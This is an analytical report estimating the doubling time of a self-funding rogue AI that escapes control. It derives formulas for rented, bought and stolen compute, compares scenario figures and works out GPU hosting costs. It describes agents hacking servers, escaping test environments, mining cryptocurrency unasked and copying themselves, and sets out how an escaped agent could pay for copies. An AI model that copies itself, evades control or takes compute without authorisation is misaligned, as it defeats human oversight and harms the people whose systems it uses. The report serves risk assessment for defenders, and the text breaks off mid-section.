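# How fast an unhindered rogue AI could grow its compute and revenue: estimates of the doubling time

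## What is being estimated, and how is a doubling time worked out?

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs outside any person's or organisation's control. AI systems run on computing hardware, mostly AI chips (GPUs), called compute, which an owner normally pays for. A rogue AI that earned money could pay for its own compute, and if it earned more than it spent, it could use the surplus to get more compute, run more copies of itself and earn still more. This growth compounds, so its speed is usually measured by a doubling time, the time in which the AI's compute or revenue doubles. Estimates for a rogue AI that nobody tries to stop range from under an hour to many years. They differ partly because an AI that rents its computers, one that buys them and one that breaks into them grow according to three different formulas.

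### The loop from money to copies

The idea took its standard form in 2023 at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, named a cluster of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". On their definition an AI has the capability to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

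- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else of value that it holds, into additional computing power;
- set up its weights (the numbers that training produces, which make the model what it is) and its supporting software on fresh machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The first three abilities let the AI buy computing power, use it to run copies of itself, and have those copies earn money to buy more. The fourth lets it continue this cycle when a client stops paying or a website changes its rules.

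Escape from a developer's computers is not on the list. Kinniment and colleagues left it out on purpose, because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if somebody had already leaked or stolen the weights. An estimate of growth starts from the same place: the AI is already out, it has its weights and perhaps a little money, and the open question is how fast it gets bigger. The definition contains no speed. An AI that needed ten years to double would satisfy it as well as one that needed a week, although the first would be a curiosity and the second an emergency. (The four agents that METR tested in 2023, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude, completed only the easiest of twelve tasks. That result is now history.)

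*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with separate economic and replication loops. In the economic loop, an agent earns, holds and spends funds, often through a cryptocurrency wallet because it has no legal identity to show a bank. The replication loop starts once the agent's savings exceed the price of a new copy. The agent then rents a server, sends over its code and settings, and starts the copy, which can earn and copy itself in turn.

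A rogue AI grows by running more copies of itself. Developers train a model once, at great expense. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and it costs money for every hour of work. An instance is one running copy working on its own tasks. Copying the file of weights costs almost nothing, but a copy earns money only when it runs. Each instance needs hardware to run on, so compute is the quantity to count.

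The AI also needs to be able to copy its weights to new machines. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, defined self-replication as creating a running, separate copy with the same functions as the original. For that reason they tested mainly open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If the original and its copy both call a company's proprietary model over the internet, both stop when the company switches off its server. A rogue AI could in principle buy inference from such a company, and Qu and colleagues point to services that accept cryptocurrency for it, but the company could then shut the AI down by closing its account. An open-weight model, or a proprietary one whose weights have leaked, avoids this dependence.

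### What "unhindered" leaves in and takes out

An unhindered rogue AI is one that nobody is trying to find or shut down. It still faces ordinary business troubles, such as server crashes, clients who reject bad work, identity checks on payment platforms, and competitors who bid for the same jobs. Under this definition, a cloud company that asks every new customer for a passport doesn't count as a hindrance, but one that searches its records for this particular AI does.

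According to Qu and colleagues, a population of copies persists when it starts new instances faster than others take them down. "Unhindered" means the takedown rate is zero. For illustration, if a population grows by 1.35% a day, it doubles in 51 days. If defenders shut down 1% of the instances every day, and the money tied up in them were lost, net growth would fall to 0.35% a day and the doubling time would rise to about 197 days. If they shut down 1.35% a day, the population would not grow at all. An unhindered estimate is therefore close to a ceiling on speed for a given set of earnings and costs. Defenders can use it to judge roughly how long they have if they fail to notice the population.

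### Is there one already?

No self-sustaining rogue AI was publicly known as of October 2026. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 9 October 2026) sorts rogue behaviour into four types. Two had already happened, because AI agents had broken into other people's systems and had broken out of the environments meant to contain them. Sourbut's running example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He still called the other two types, which include full escape, hypothetical, though perhaps close. Qu and colleagues, writing in April, also noted that there were no fully self-sovereign agents, and thought this was partly because covering costs is difficult.

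Pieces of the loop exist separately. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes ROME, an agent from a laboratory associated with Alibaba, which mined cryptocurrency without instructions on GPUs meant for its own training. ROME used hardware that somebody else had paid for and did not spend the proceeds on copies of itself. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents EternalSeedBox, a system deliberately built to buy servers for its copies. Older self-replicating programs, such as those in the Tierra simulation, competed for processor time inside one machine's memory, and copying used no resources outside it. Each copy of EternalSeedBox costs real Bitcoin and runs on a server rented from a commercial marketplace, which the paper claims is a first. EternalSeedBox is far from an AI that has escaped its owner's control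 and supports itself, but it does show that software can buy servers without a person making the purchase.

It is also unclear whether today's systems would try. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that leading agents have attempted to copy themselves in controlled evaluations, but that current systems may not yet have any persistent motivation to do so. Some security researchers object to the word "rogue". In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University argues that the agents in the summer's incidents did what their training rewarded, inside badly secured test environments. This objection affects how likely a rogue AI is to appear, but not the growth calculation, since an AI that copies itself because of a careless instruction has the same expenses as one pursuing its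 own goals.

One scenario, the *AI 2027* - Rogue Replication Timeline, had the first rogue AIs emerging in mid-2026 and growing to roughly 100,000 instances by November of that year. By early October, nothing on the public record resembled this. A small self-funding population could perhaps go unnoticed, since it would look like any other paying customer, but a population of 100,000 would be much harder to miss.

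### Rented compute

Take the renting AI first, since it needs the least money to begin. Two quantities set its speed.

The revenue ratio, written m, is the money the AI earns per dollar of total running cost. Above 1 the AI can grow, and below 1 it shrinks. The word "total" matters. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as expected revenue at least equal to operating cost, and they count five items in that cost: inference, outside tools and services, cloud computing and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts and retries. Break-even is m = 1. Suppose an instance earns $100 a day, pays $60 for its GPUs and $20 for everything else. Its revenue ratio is 100/80, or 1.25. Somebody who counted only the GPUs would get 1.67 and, with the monthly cycle used below, a doubling time of 41 days where the true one is 93. (These dollar amounts are invented; measured costs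 are a separate matter.)

The reinvestment cycle, written L, is the number of days from spending a dollar on compute until the money it earned can be spent again. It includes the time to do a job, the time the client takes to accept it, any time the payment platform holds the money, and the time to rent another server and start a copy of the AI on it. An AI that finishes a job in ten minutes and waits thirty days for the payment has a cycle of about thirty days.

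Suppose the AI puts everything it earns back into compute. Each cycle multiplies its funds by m. After one cycle a starting sum F has become F × m, after two F × m², and after n cycles F × mⁿ. The funds have doubled when mⁿ = 2. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives n = ln 2 / ln m, and since each cycle lasts L days:

**doubling time = L × ln 2 / ln m**

With an illustrative cycle of 30 days, the formula gives these results:

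| Revenue ratio m | Cycles needed to double | Doubling time at L = 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 218 days |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 51 days |
| 2 | 1 | 30 days |

Cutting the cycle to 7 days, with m at 1.5, shortens the doubling time to 12 days. Doubling time is proportional to the cycle length L, so an AI that gets its money in a quarter of the time grows four times as fast.

The effect of m is much less even. Close to break-even, ln m is nearly the same as m − 1, the profit on each dollar spent, so halving the profit roughly doubles the doubling time. At m = 1.05 the 218 days become 426, and at m = 1.01 they become about 2,090, or nearly six years. At m = 0.9 the funds halve every 197 days. An analyst who knows the AI's revenue and costs to within 10%, which would be very good for a question like this, may still be unable to tell whether its funds would slowly grow or slowly run out.

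When m is already high, even large changes in it have rather little effect on the doubling time. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run, does the work of a human knowledge worker, and brings in $20 or even $200 an hour. The passage is about the whole economy, not a rogue AI, but its figures make a useful extreme case. If the $2 were the only cost, m would be 10 or 100, and a 30-day cycle would give doubling times of 9 days and 4.5 days. The tenfold rise in earnings saves only 4.5 days because, at that point, growth is limited mainly by the delay before revenue arrives.

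Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the same formula for a different feedback loop, in which AI systems do the research for their own successors. He separates the generation time, which is the time to go once around the loop, from the doubling time, which is the generation time divided by the base-2 logarithm of the growth per loop. With L as the generation time and m as the growth per loop, this is the rented-compute formula. He keeps the two apart because a doubling time combines how long a loop takes with how much it yields, and that reason applies here too. A 30-day cycle that doubles the money and a 60-day cycle that quadruples it both have a doubling time of 30 days, but they would respond quite differently to a faster payment system or a fall in prices. An estimate that reports only the doubling time doesn't show which kind of loop its author had in mind.

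The derivation makes two assumptions that favor the AI. First, it assumes that the AI reinvests everything. Qu and colleagues expect an agent to hold reserves against bad luck. If an AI with m = 1.5 set aside half of its surplus each cycle, its funds would grow by a factor of only 1.25 per cycle, and its doubling time would be 93 days instead of 51. Second, the derivation assumes that the AI can pay its bills until revenue arrives. An instance that costs $80 a day and gets its first payment after 30 days needs $2,400 to start, even if it would be profitable.

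### Bought hardware

An AI that buys machines outright pays for years of computing in advance. Its growth depends on how fast it can earn enough from the machines it owns to buy another.

Let each machine cost P dollars and bring in a steady net income of c dollars a year, after electricity, hosting, repairs and every other running expense. An AI with N machines has N × c dollars a year to spend, which buys N × c / P new machines a year. The fleet therefore grows at a constant proportional rate of c / P. Any quantity that grows smoothly at a constant rate g doubles in ln 2 / g, so:

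**doubling time = ln 2 × purchase price / yearly net income**

If a $30,000 machine nets $50 a day, both figures again illustrative, it nets $18,250 a year and pays for itself in 600 days. Multiplying 600 days by ln 2, about 0.69, gives a doubling time of 416 days.

The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because new machines start earning before the old ones have finished paying for themselves. A small fleet benefits less from this. An AI with a single machine must save for the full 600 days to buy its second. With two machines working, the third takes 300 days and the fourth takes 200, so the second doubling takes 500 days. The next, from four machines to eight, takes about 456. The doubling time approaches 416 days as the fleet grows, so the formula somewhat underestimates it for an AI that starts small.

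It is also optimistic about wear, because chips fail and go out of date, and part of the income has to go toward replacing them. If a fifth of the chips needed replacing each year, the growth rate would fall from 1/600 a day to about 1/600 − 1/1,825, and the doubling time would lengthen from 416 days to about 620. If hardware wore out before it had earned back its price, there would be no growth, even with a high daily profit.

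Suppose an AI instead rents an instance for $100 a day and earns $150 a day from it. It makes the same $50 a day as the owner of the $30,000 machine, but with a revenue ratio of 1.5 and a 30-day cycle, it doubles in 51 days rather than 416. The renter grows faster because each instance ties up only 30 days of costs, or $3,000, while the owner's ties up $30,000. Owners normally keep more of each dollar they earn because they don't pay a rental provider's margin, and over several years that can make buying the better investment. For fast growth from a small start, renting is much better in this example, provided that somebody will rent to the AI.

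### Compute taken without payment

The third kind of AI takes over machines instead of buying compute. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, told Gulf News that an AI runs on outside GPUs either because it is paying or because the people who do pay "just don't know that you're there". In the second case, the growth of compute depends on how often the AI tries to take over another machine and how often it succeeds, not on m or L.

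Let every instance make one attempt in each period T, and let p be the chance that the attempt yields enough hardware for one more instance. After one period N instances have become, on average, N × (1 + p), because the old ones are still running and a fraction p of them have each added one. The reasoning from the rented case then applies, with 1 + p in place of m:

**doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln(1 + p)**

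If every attempt succeeds, p is 1 and the doubling time is T. If one in ten succeeds, the doubling time is 7.3 times T. Growth is faster when each success brings in more hardware. If a success brought in hardware for ten instances, p in the formula would become 10p, and a 10% success rate would double the population every period.

Pan and colleagues provide roughly the right kind of numbers, though for a much easier problem. They asked 32 AI systems, ten times each, to set up a working copy of themselves on a target machine. Each system had to get access to the machine, transfer its code and weights, install and start the model, and start the software that lets the model act. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. Success rates rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The largest models had a time limit of two hours. With p = 0.7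 and T = 2 hours, the formula gives a doubling time of 2.6 hours. With p = 0.1 and the same T, it gives 14.5 hours.

Pan and colleagues do not claim those doubling times, which are calculated from the test results. The target was a container (a lightweight virtual machine) that the experimenters had prepared on their own server. An AI outside the test would have to find a computer with suitable GPUs, break into it, avoid disrupting the owner's work, and keep finding more computers. At 2.6 hours per doubling, ten doublings take 26 hours and turn one instance into 1,024. A calculation that holds p constant assumes that the supply of badly defended machines with large GPUs keeps pace with that growth.

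Even so, the formula explains why some estimates are very short. Earning money takes days because other people have to accept work and send payments. Theft requires neither, so T can be as short as the time it takes to transfer a large file and start a program.

### Why compute and revenue can part company

For the renting AI, it seems natural to use one doubling time for both compute and revenue. Revenue equals m times total running cost, and total running cost equals the number of instances times the cost of each. If m and the cost per instance stay the same, doubling the number of instances doubles revenue.

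There are good reasons to expect m to fall as the AI grows. The AI would presumably take the best-paid work first, and thousands of copies bidding for the same jobs would push down the price. Suppose m falls from 1.5 to 1.2 while compute doubles. Revenue then rises by only 60% (2 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 1.6). With a 30-day cycle, the next doubling of compute takes 114 days at m = 1.2, rather than the 51 days in the first estimate. If m falls to 1, compute and revenue both stop growing.

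The ratio could also rise. In one arrangement that Qu and colleagues consider, each copy keeps its own wallet and all its revenue. If the copies differ in their methods, the ones that earn the most per dollar will buy the most new copies, and the population's average m will rise even if no copy improves. Cheaper computing would also raise m and let the same revenue support more copies.

An AI that steals compute can double it in hours while its revenue stays at zero. An AI with 10,000 GPUs and no money poses a different problem from one with 100 GPUs and a profitable business, so a quoted doubling time means little unless its author says whether it refers to compute or revenue.

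None of the three formulas holds indefinitely, because each assumes a constant proportional rate of growth. Ord points out that exponential growth often describes the start of a process well but later turns out to have been the lower part of an S-shaped curve. The simplest such curve multiplies the growth rate by 1 − A/K, where A is the present size and K the ceiling. For a rogue AI, the ceiling might be the amount of paid work it can win or the number of GPUs it can get. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by a tenth, too little to notice. At half the ceiling, it has fallen by half, and the AI never completes another doubling, because it approaches K without reaching it.

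## What growth figures have been published?

Hardly anyone has published a doubling time for a rogue AI. Writers have more often given an hourly income, a head count or a rate of return. The formulas for rented, bought and stolen compute convert most of these into doubling times. A few figures can't be converted because they describe only how many copies could exist or when the danger might begin.

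### One dollar an hour

The simplest figure is a break-even point from an argument made in 2024. If a GPU costs $1 an hour, an AI that could steadily earn $1 an hour on its own could pay for the hardware it runs on, and something like exponential growth would follow. The argument includes no growth rate. Its author expected the number of AIs to level off and worried more about persistence, since even a population that had stopped growing could be very hard to get rid of, like an endemic virus.

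An AI that earns $1 an hour has a revenue ratio of 1 and breaks even, so its growth depends on how much more than that it earns. If it reinvests every 30 days, it doubles its compute in 114 days at $1.20 an hour and in 19 days at $3 an hour.

The threshold is also higher than the rent on one GPU. The AI owes rent whether or not it has work, so if it has customers for only half the day, it must earn $2 per working hour. Large models need more than one GPU, and an AI that rents eight at the same price and finds work half the time must earn $16 per working hour to cover the hardware alone. Many human freelancers charge more than that, so the threshold doesn't look absurdly high, although one early objection was that competition from companies legally running the same models would eliminate the profit.

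### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Alvin Ånestrand, who writes the blog Forecasting AI Futures, has estimated the size of a rogue AI population at successive dates. His May 2025 scenario, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which a fictional company builds increasingly capable models named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. In Ånestrand's version, somebody releases a capable open-weight model in mid-2026. Some people run it carelessly, and others set it loose on purpose, often with cryptocurrency to get started. About 70% of the copies focus on earning money, legally and illegally, and spend most of it on more computing power.

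Ånestrand puts the population at about 100,000 instances in November 2026, about 1 million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. The doubling times below are calculated from these counts. Growing tenfold takes 3.32 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 10). The events he lists under "early 2027" run from February to April, so the first two counts are three to five months apart, or 91 to 152 days. Dividing by 3.32 gives a doubling time of 27 to 46 days.

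The rate is not constant. Growth from 1 million to 1.7 million is 0.77 of a doubling, so if that took two to four months, the doubling time had lengthened to between 80 and 159 days. The pace before November depends on how many copies people launched at the start, which the scenario does not specify. To reach 100,000 by mid-November, the population would have had to double every 21 days if it started with 1,000 copies at the beginning of July, or every 41 days if it started with 10,000.

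To grow tenfold in three to five months on its own earnings, a population with a 30-day reinvestment cycle would need to earn roughly $1.60 to $2.10 per dollar of running cost. With a 7-day cycle, it would need $1.11 to $1.19. Those margins are demanding but not unrealistic. They assume the population pays for all its own growth, however, and the one in the scenario gets a good deal of help. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, the United States and China both deploy AIs for cyberwarfare, and Agent-2 then leaks to anyone with enough hardware to run it. The share of instances in cyberwarfare rises from 20% to 25%, which is an increase from about 20,000 to about 250,000. More than a quarter of the 900,000 new instances are therefore in a category that starts with state resources, so the whole increase should not be read as compound growth from earnings.

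Other parts of the scenario slow the population's growth. Many of the money-earning AIs pay part of their income to the people who launched them. Governments form teams to hunt rogue AIs. During the months of tenfold growth, they also require cloud companies to check customers' identities thoroughly, and many make it a crime to pay a rogue AI. If the authorities removed 1% of instances a day, to take an illustrative figure, the population would have doubled every 20 to 28 days without those removals. The true effect on the money-earners may be smaller, because most enforcement in the scenario targets the 3% of AIs with destructive goals. The 27 to 46 days is therefore not an unhindered estimate, and correcting it would require knowing the number of instances that the authorities removed and the number that outsiders added.

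#### The ceiling

The analyses supporting the scenario include a "Rogue AI Count Forecast" with a saturation level, the population at which bottlenecks make further growth difficult. In November 2026 the rogue AIs have not yet reached it. Ånestrand gave a rough idea of the level in his reply to a reader who suggested that he had underestimated the effects of rogue AI. He said that he had also expected larger effects at first, but that AIs based on Agent-2 are too large for the population to exceed "a few million instances at most".

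Hosting costs make a ceiling of that order plausible. At $1 an hour per instance, a million instances cost $24 million a day, or about $8.8 billion a year. Agent-2 is a very large model, and if each instance needed eight GPUs at $1 an hour each, the total would be about $70 billion a year. The population would have to bring in that much from customers and victims just to stay the same size.

A ceiling of 3 million would not by itself produce the slowdown in the scenario. On the simplest S-shaped curve, a population that took four months to grow from 100,000 to 1 million would reach 1.7 million in about six more weeks, but the scenario allows two to four months. Either the effective ceiling is nearer 2 million or the new laws and monitoring are having an effect, and the three counts are not enough to tell which.

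#### November 2026 in fact

The first of Ånestrand's dates has arrived, but no one has publicly shown that the population he described exists. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the year's best-known incident, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and gained full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Even if each of those servers had hosted a copy, the total would have been at least a thousand times smaller than 100,000.

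In November, some people briefly suspected that a superintelligence had caused outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, repeated a technology contact's belief that one could be responsible, though he also said he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. Later explanations were a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft. IBTimes UK found no official or company that had reported evidence of malicious activity.

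This is stronger evidence against Ånestrand's start date than against his growth rate. He counts growth from the release of a model that can survive on its own, and if nobody has released one yet, his estimated doubling time of 27 to 46 days is untested.

### How many copies the training hardware could run

Some of the largest numbers in discussions of rogue AI are estimates of how many copies of an AI could run at once. The best-known comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that the first AI able to do more or less any intellectual task a person can do would arrive around 2036, and took its computing requirements from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Because training such a system takes far more computation than running it, Karnofsky concluded that whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred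 million copies for about a year each, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The calculation divides the computation used in training by the computation that one copy needs in a year, so the result doesn't depend on how fast the population later grows. The training hardware also belongs to the developer, or to a company that rents it to the developer. A rogue AI that escaped with only its weights would leave that hardware behind and might start with a single server.

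Karnofsky writes that the copies could earn money and buy or rent more hardware, which "could quickly lead" to billions of them. He doesn't say how quickly, and the possible rates vary widely. Going from 300 million copies to 3 billion takes 3.32 doublings, so the doubling time would be 110 days if that took one year and about 18 months if it took five. He also mentions that the AIs could find ways to use computing power more efficiently and so run more copies on the same machines, in which case the number of copies could double without any increase in compute.

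A more recent count from 80,000 Hours includes a growth rate. It says the number of AI chips produced is doubling roughly every year, so a world able to run 270 million AIs in one year could run about 540 million in the next. Chipmakers and their customers pay for that growth, so it isn't an estimate of what a rogue AI could finance, but it is a useful comparison for such estimates. A rogue population that doubled every 36 days would grow about a thousandfold in a year, while the supply of hardware doubled. If it began the year with 0.2% of the world's AI hardware, it would need all of it by the end. A rogue population could therefore keep doubling every few weeks only while it used a small share of the world's hardware.

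### Robots that pay for themselves

The closest published calculation of self-financed growth is for robots in the ordinary economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a robot that yields a 200% annual return and so pays for itself in less than six months. If the owners spent the whole return on more robots, the formula for bought hardware would give a doubling time of 0.69 / 2 years, or about 127 days. If they spent half of it, the doubling time would be 253 days. The paper itself gives only a doubling time "measured in months".

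According to the paper, self-financing gives a soft lower bound on the growth rate. Outside investors would rush to invest in anything that returned 200% a year, and the number of robots could then grow as fast as factories could build them. A rogue AI has less access to outside investment because it can't openly sell shares, although the people who launch AIs with starting funds in Ånestrand's scenario are investors of a sort. For an AI without backers, the self-financed rate is closer to an upper limit.

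The 200% figure is an assumption about advanced robots, and the doubling time is inversely proportional to it. If a server returned 50% of its price each year, still an excellent investment by ordinary standards, the doubling time would be about 17 months.

### Estimates from 2026

Most of the figures published in 2026 are dates rather than growth rates. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagined a swarm of agents that behaved like the ones in the Hugging Face attack but were more capable. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines). That range is his estimate of when AI systems could have this ability, and he gives no figure for how fast the botnet would then spread.

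Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die* reports that researchers in an Anthropic study expect small models to be able to replicate across ordinary household devices by the end of 2026. This is an investment newsletter's summary, so it deserves some caution. In one experiment, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but the $825 worth of hardware produced only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 34,000 a day. A population of such copies could double several times and still be able to do very little work, so the number of copies can be a poor measure of compute.

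*On economics of A S I agents* models when AI agents could reach various dangerous milestones. It estimates that the most dangerous ones would be delayed by one to two years if the length of tasks that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate doubled every 14 months instead of every 7. These doubling times don't measure growth in compute or revenue. An agent could handle tasks twice as long without running any extra copies.

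Security researchers have also found criminals trying something similar to the economic loop. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes a campaign, built by people and discovered by Symantec, whose design could let each break-in pay for the next. Symantec did not say how many victims the campaign had, so a growth rate can't be calculated from it. The only 2026 source that does provide a rate is a simulator from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. The simulator, described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, assumes an unlimited supply of targets.

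In fiction about AI takeovers, the AI usually acquires computers very fast, with no calculation of how it could. In one story, an AI called Clippy raises money through a cryptocurrency scheme, takes over a billion devices through a flaw in Linux, and wipes out humanity within a month of its arrival. Going from one device to a billion takes 30 doublings, so each would have to take about a day or less. That speed serves the plot and isn't evidence that a real AI could grow that fast.

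### The figures compared

The doubling times in this table were calculated from the figures in each source. They refer to the number of instances, except for the one about robots.

| Source | Date | Stated figure | Implied doubling time | Assumption that carries it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research's simulator, in The Decoder | 2026 | 13,000 copies within 12 hours | 53 minutes, starting from one copy | Vulnerable machines never run out |
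| *AI 2027* - Rogue Replication Timeline | May 2025 | 100,000 instances in November 2026, 1 million in early 2027 | 27–46 days | A stronger model leaks, and people and states add copies |
| *AI 2027* - Rogue Replication Timeline | May 2025 | 1 million instances in early 2027, 1.7 million by mid-2027 | 80–159 days | Bottlenecks and government action slow the growth |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 2025 | 200% annual return on a robot | 127 days | Owners spend all the income on more robots |
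| The $1-an-hour argument | 2024 | Income equal to the $1 hourly cost of a GPU | None; no growth at exactly $1 | The GPU is the only cost, and paid work never stops |
| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes | 2022 | Several hundred million copies for about a year | None; the figure is a stock | The copies have as much computing power as training used |
| Amodei, in IBTimes UK | September 2026 | Able to take over the internet in 6–12 months | None; the figure is a date | Agents become more capable and still misbehave |

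## What does it cost to keep an instance running?

Running costs are the denominator of the revenue ratio m, and were put at $1 an hour in the 2024 break-even argument. For a large open-weight model in late 2026, the hardware alone costs about $28 an hour, but many instances can share it, so the cost per instance depends mostly on how many do.

### From weights to rent

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it, or it runs far too slowly to earn enough to cover its running costs. Their size is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one, usually one or two. Half a byte is possible but somewhat reduces the quality of the output.

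Qwen3.5-27B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 27 GB at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, according to *NVIDIA H200 rental price per hour* on the price tracker gpu-cost.pages.dev, so the model fits on one GPU with 114 GB to spare.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the large open-weight models of 2026. If it has a trillion parameters, as its predecessor Kimi K2 did, it needs 1,000 GB of memory at one byte per parameter. That requires eight H200 GPUs, which hold 1,128 GB, because seven hold only 987 GB. Cloud companies normally put eight GPUs in one server. If K3 has two trillion parameters, it needs two servers or storage at half a byte per parameter. Frontier models can need even more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that one instance uses a few dozen GPUs.

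Rents for the same GPU vary by a factor of two or more. *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?*, a July price comparison by the GPU rental company Hyperbolic, lists the H200 at $3.49 an hour from Hyperbolic itself and about $6.31 from CoreWeave, which rents it only in eight-GPU servers at $50.44 an hour. Spot capacity, which a provider can take back at short notice, went for as little as $2.38 an hour per GPU in June, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev. The older H100 rented for between $1.49 and $6.98 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), but it has less memory, so a large model needs more of them.

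At $3.49 an hour, one H200 costs about $84 a day. Eight cost $27.92 an hour, or $670 a day.

The newer B200 might be a better bargain. It has 192 GB of memory and rents from $3.50 an hour, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA B200 rental price per hour*. Six of them would hold the trillion-parameter model for $21 an hour, if a provider would rent out six at a time. All these prices apply only if the AI can find GPUs to rent, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a market with almost no availability in early 2026.

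### What an agent uses in an hour

How many instances can share a server depends on how fast each one uses tokens. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test in which agents search an archive of scanned financial records, reports each agent's total working time and token count. Dividing tokens by time shows that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 generated about 136,000 tokens an hour, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 112,000 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 28,000, a range of 8 to 38 tokens a second.

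The agents took in between 13 and 21 million tokens an hour, far more than they wrote. An agent works in turns (read a file, run a program, look at the result), and each time its software sends the model the whole conversation so far. As *The Harness Effect* (2026) explains, total input therefore grows with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a 10-turn job uses 55,000 input tokens and a 100-turn job uses about 5 million.

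Caching makes it affordable to keep an instance running. The server stores the results of processing the earlier conversation and processes only what is new. Providers typically charge about a tenth of the normal input price for the cached part.

Even so, *The Harness Effect* attributes nearly the whole bill to input, because production agents read about 100 tokens for each one they write. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents running on Kimi K3, found that output made up at least half of the spending, even though cached input made up 90–94% of the tokens. The ratio of input to output was lower there, and at K3's prices a generated token costs as much as 50 cached ones. An agent that reads a lot and writes little, as Sol did, costs less per token handled than one that thinks at length.

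### Sharing one server

To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory. Nvidia rates the H200's memory at 4.8 terabytes a second, so the GPU can read the 27 GB of Qwen3.5-27B at most about 178 times a second. This limits a single conversation to about 178 tokens a second without tricks such as guessing several tokens ahead. But once the GPU has read the weights, it can apply them to many conversations at the same time and produce a token for each. This is called batching. An article in Tom's Hardware on a benchmark of AI servers explains that this is why a GPU produces the most when it serves many clients at once.

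Running only one instance, at 28 tokens a second, wastes most of the money spent on the server. Adding more instances costs almost nothing until the server runs out of speed or memory. Memory can run out first. The eight H200s have 128 GB left after loading the trillion-parameter model, so if each agent's cached conversation took up 7 GB, there would be room for 18 agents.

The cost per instance, for a server with enough instances to fill it, is:

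**cost per instance-hour = GPUs × hourly rent × tokens an agent generates per hour / (tokens the server generates per second × 3,600 × share of time busy)**

Suppose the server generates 1,000 tokens a second across all conversations, and each instance uses 100,000 tokens an hour. Demand comes in bursts, so assume the server is busy half the time. It can then support 1,000 × 3,600 × 0.5 / 100,000 = 18 instances, at $27.92 / 18 = $1.55 an hour each. The speed and the busy share are assumptions, and the cost per instance is inversely proportional to both. A server twice as fast would cut it to $0.78 if its memory could hold 36 conversations.

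The next table adds another invented figure, that each instance earns $3 an hour, and leaves out all costs except hardware.

| Instances | Servers | Hardware cost per instance-hour | Revenue ratio m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $27.92 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1 | $5.58 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1 | $2.79 | 1.07 |
| 18 | 1 | $1.55 | 1.93 |
| 19 | 2 | $2.94 | 1.02 |
| 36 | 2 | $1.55 | 1.93 |

This AI loses money with nine instances or fewer but earns nearly twice its costs with 18, even though each instance does the same work in both cases. The rented-compute formula assumes a constant m, so it doesn't apply until the first server is reasonably full. The 19th instance needs a second server, which wipes out almost all of the profit until more instances are added. By the fiftieth server, a new one adds only 2% to the bill, and the formula is a good approximation.

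Batching also sets a minimum starting budget. If the first payment arrives after 30 days, the AI needs about $20,100 to rent eight H200s until then, or $36,300 at CoreWeave's price. It also needs enough work for ten instances from the beginning.

The small model runs on a single GPU, which costs about $2,500. If that GPU generated 500 tokens a second, with the other assumptions unchanged, it would support nine instances at $0.39 an hour each. But a 27-billion-parameter model might not be able to find paying work for nine instances.

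### Renting GPUs or buying tokens

An AI can avoid the minimum by buying tokens from a provider that batches requests from many customers. The AI then pays only for the tokens it uses, and nothing while it waits for a client.

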